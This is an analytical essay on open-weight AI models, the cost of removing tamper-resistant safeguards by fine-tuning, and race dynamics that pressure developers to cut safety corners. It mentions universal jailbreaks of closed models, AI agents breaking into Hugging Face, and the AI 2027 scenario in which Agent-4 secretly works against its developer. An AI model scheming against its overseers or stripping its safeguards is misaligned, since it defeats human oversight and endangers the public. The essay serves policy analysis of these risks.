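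Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive attempts to remove them through further training. Researchers usually measure them by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning it takes to restore the dangerous behaviour. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* finds that the safeguards are improving but that the barriers are still "frighteningly low". It predicts that attackers will stop needing engineering skill as AI agents learn to do the work, which would leave cost as the only barrier.

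The s1 team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model for a harmless purpose, using about $20 of rented computing power. A safeguard that made similar training a hundred times as expensive would raise the price to $2,000. That might discourage a lone attacker, but probably not an organised group. Larger models cost more to retrain, so the same safeguard would protect them better.

Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant models will ever exist, and notes that closed models are not tamper-proof either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. The developers of these models can fix those weaknesses for every user. Some companies now offer separate filters for open models, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images. These filters help businesses run open models responsibly, but attackers won't install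 them.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model becomes when trained for misuse before deciding whether to publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even the version trained for misuse was weaker than the closed o3, which was itself below the company's "High" level for biological risk. That was a sensible reason to publish in August 2025, but such a comparison is no longer reassuring once the closed model is itself dangerous.

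### Whether hacking alarmed governments first

Scott Alexander predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. By September 2026, AI executives and biosecurity experts were saying that biology might be the next field to need securing, after cybersecurity, according to The Irish Times. Mythos had caused alarm about hacking in the spring, and the break-in at Hugging Face added to it in July. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said he expected a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year.

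The order is therefore as Alexander predicted, at least for governments. Developers had worried about biology for longer, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 covered both dangers. The trial with novices suggests that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle in 2025, which supports one of Alexander's reasons, that hacking needs no laboratory.

He also expected the early alarm to help biosafety, because governments would have to deal with AI hackers first and might already have some regulation in place when AI mastered bioweapons. That has hardly happened yet for open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk applies to certain closed models but reportedly not to open ones. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse, although its draft export controls could restrict the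 publication of weights. If Hausenloy is right about the timing, governments have until about September 2027 to extend rules made for closed models and hacking to cover open models and biology.

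## Followers and the leader's incentive to cut safety corners

The lag between a leading developer and its followers gives defenders time to fix their software, but it also limits how careful the leader can be. Rivals catch up while the leader pauses to test or repair a model, so a leader that insists on staying ahead can pause for no longer than its lead.

### How much delay a lead buys

The table shows what leads of 2, 4 and 12 months allow. It assumes that the follower keeps improving at the leader's normal pace.

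| Lead | Longest full stop | Position after a three-month stop | How long the leader can work at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month behind | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month ahead | 16 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months ahead | 4 years |

Routine safety precautions slow a leading company far less than halting development would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the US–China race by perhaps 1–2%. If this means 2% slower progress, the leader loses about a week of its lead each year, and a company two months ahead could take these precautions for eight years without losing its lead. A short lead becomes a problem mainly when a model looks dangerous enough to justify halting development.

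A company can also delay a release while it keeps improving the model in-house, which loses it sales but preserves its technical lead. A rival's secret project therefore discourages a leader from pausing development, while a competing product discourages it from delaying a release. *AI 2027* includes an example of each.

### The October and July decisions in *AI 2027*

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to stop using the model, bring back the weaker Agent-3 and have it design a system that people can understand. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead because DeepCent is two months behind. In October, the chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at "almost-full-speed".

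OpenBrain may have more than two months available. In August, DeepCent was progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two. But going back to Agent-3 would immediately give up part of OpenBrain's lead. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain regains a small lead only after the government gives it other companies' computing power, so a government willing to take such steps can give a leader more time for safety.

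In July, the pressure is commercial, and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in response to new models from the trailing American companies. Outside evaluators get the model only a week before the release, and OpenBrain goes ahead despite their alarming results on bioweapons. In April its safety team had put less emphasis on preventing misuse, because the company expected to keep Agent-3 in-house.

OpenBrain is at least six months ahead of these competitors, so it could have tested for much longer without losing its technical lead. The scene suggests that even a long lead doesn't make a company careful about releases if it wants to win customers. But Agent-3-mini resists jailbreaks, so the short evaluation causes no disaster in the story. An open-weight model had also helped prompt an OpenBrain release in early 2026.

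### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

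A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can still win, but only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

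For example, if Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth no more than letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, letting it win would be worth 0.25 to the second team, and undercutting it would be worth almost 0.3. The second team would then race, so the leader has to choose a lower safety level to prevent this.

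Safety therefore rises in proportion to the lead. If a 12-month lead were just enough for complete safety at maximum enmity, a four-month lead would allow a safety level of one third and a two-month lead one sixth. Halving the enmity would double the safety level for both shorter leads.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1. At this value, a team gains as many points by abandoning all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

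| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams does not raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams have less need to take risks.

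Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that can't see a close rival feels less pressure to take them. The risk also falls when capability matters more. With two teams at maximum enmity, doubling μ to 2 cuts the three risks to 0%, 33% and 42%.

### What changes when a follower publishes its weights

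In the version of the model where all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its enmity and its lead over the second team. If the second team publishes its weights, weaker teams can catch up to it, but the leader's lead stays the same. In the model, the leader therefore has no more reason to fear an open follower than a closed one of equal ability. But several of the model's assumptions fail when a follower publishes its weights.

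The model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. With published weights, many people run the same AI, and each can remove its safeguards. If ten groups each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all ten avoided one would be about 60%.

The model also fixes the number of teams and draws their capabilities independently, but published weights let newcomers enter the race and raise many teams' capabilities together. Rivals can also test the follower's AI themselves, which gives them better information. In the model, better information tends to make teams take more risks. However, the leader learns only about what the follower has published, and the follower may have a better system in-house.

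Finally, the model assumes that winning is worth the same however soon others can copy the result. If everyone soon gets the winner's AI, winning is worth less and losing is less bad, which would make the race safer, as lower enmity does.

Open followers also put pressure on a leader in ways the model leaves out. For example, they reduce its revenue, which leaves it with less money for research and safety and more reason to release its next model quickly.

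Open followers also make agreements harder. Suppose three closed companies, all within a month of one another, agree to slow down together. They no longer have to worry about each other, only about their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. A closed developer that joins later can withdraw its model from sale. An open developer can promise not to publish its next model, but it can't withdraw the one it has already released.

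The leader also can't tell how many rivals an open model has helped. To judge whether it can pause for three months without losing its lead, it can watch a few large competitors, but not everyone who has downloaded a near-frontier model. Few of those users have enough chips to train a better model, so in practice the leader mainly needs to watch the ones who do.

### Why open followers might slow the race

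Companies have less reason to race for an advance that others will soon copy. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Anthropic's Dario Amodei to support a law requiring open weights for any AI model that a company offers to the public, with an exemption for internal and research models. Gold believes the law would slow AI development and acknowledges that it would require a real sacrifice from Anthropic.

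Suppose a new model earns its developer $1 billion a month until an equally good open model appears. With a 12-month lag, the model earns $12 billion, which would justify a $6 billion training run. With a four-month lag, it earns $4 billion, which wouldn't cover the cost of the run.

But a shorter lag makes delay more expensive. If the open model's release date is fixed, an extra month of testing costs the developer a quarter of its revenue with a four-month lag, but only a twelfth with a 12-month lag. A short lag could therefore lead to fewer large training runs and more hurried releases. Gold's law would remove the lag for public models, so a company would have a strong incentive to keep its best model in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The law would also give Chinese developers the best American public models and do little to restrain governments racing for military reasons.

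A follower may also slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The second figure draws on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that starts from the leading American developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power.

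If these figures are right, a leader can stop for longer than its lead suggests. Chinese developers trail by about 6.5 months while they have new American models to learn from, but on their own they would need about 13 months to reach the same level. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could still learn from the models already on sale, so catching up would probably take between 6.5 and 13 months.

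American companies would lose even less ground if they delayed releases but continued their research. Holding each model back for six more months would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the real gap would probably last and might widen. Restricting computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

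There is little evidence on how much of China's progress depends on American models. IFP relies partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, which covered only some skills. The dependence may be shrinking. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers will work more independently, so an American pause will slow them less.

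*America First* argues that pacing American AI would probably also slow open models in the rest of the world, including those from outside China, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimate of how much followers gain.

### Policies and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

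This is the clearest case of a developer citing a close rival as a reason not to stop. The statement covers only what Anthropic would do, and doesn't show that the company has ever found its safeguards inadequate and carried on because of a rival. The condition applies to any competitor, and other American companies were usually closer to Anthropic than the best open models were.

Developers with close rivals did stop some of their work in the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September,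 OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a leader with a close rival never pauses. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so a strong open competitor was already available when OpenAI paused in August. But a two-week pause takes up less than a quarter of a two-month lead, and both companies acted after incidents with their own models. They also paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

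Public statements suggest that longer delays would need coordination. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

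### What Amodei proposes, and how he treats followers

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

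Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Whether both can be true depends on how much the followers rely on the leader. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies keep in-house, which brings it to about nine months. Without the help that Chinese developers get from American models, the lead would be 15 to 16 months. A one-year delay would fit only within the longer lead. A two-year delay would exceed both, unless China also slowed down or chip controls held it back further.

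*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. President Trump opposes a slowdown altogether, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

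In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, but said that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

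In the race model, a leader that sees a Chinese victory as almost as bad as a disaster has an enmity close to 1, and so will accept a low level of safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. If the danger is smaller than Amodei thinks, American companies can be more careful with the same lead.

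In a July post, Amodei said that the most dangerous Chinese model would be one trained in secret and given directly to the military or security services (Free Press Journal, *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*), so his main worry about China has little to do with open weights. He also argued that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not past it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*). An open follower that depends on distillation could therefore take some of Anthropic's customers, but it would give Anthropic little reason to fear losing the technical lead.

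### Commercial pressure and safety decisions

Open models have won users. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and attributes this to their low cost and the demand for capable open models to run agents. It also finds that the most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, so even a company with the best model may keep its customers only briefly.

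Users have shifted to open models more than revenue has. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. This comparison understates the pressure on American companies, because hosting firms get much of the revenue from open models and some users pay nothing. Neither the revenue figures nor the usage figures show that a closed developer spent less on safety or shortened its tests in response to this pressure.

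Kimi K3 also gave American politicians and companies a reason to discuss stricter rules. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models. The week before, Senator Mark Warner had proposed mandatory testing of the most advanced models. If such rules became law, a strong open follower would have helped make the leaders more careful.

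The reported reasons for the 2026 pauses were incidents and weak safeguards, and the condition in Anthropic's policy reportedly concerns competitors in general. None of these explanations attributes a safety decision to an open-weight rival. This is only weak evidence that open models had no influence, because a company has little reason to admit that a competitor made it less careful.

The closest documented example is DeepSeek's withdrawn policy, which lowered the company's requirements when an open rival published a stronger model. But DeepSeek is a follower, and the rule concerned whether to publish weights, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond.
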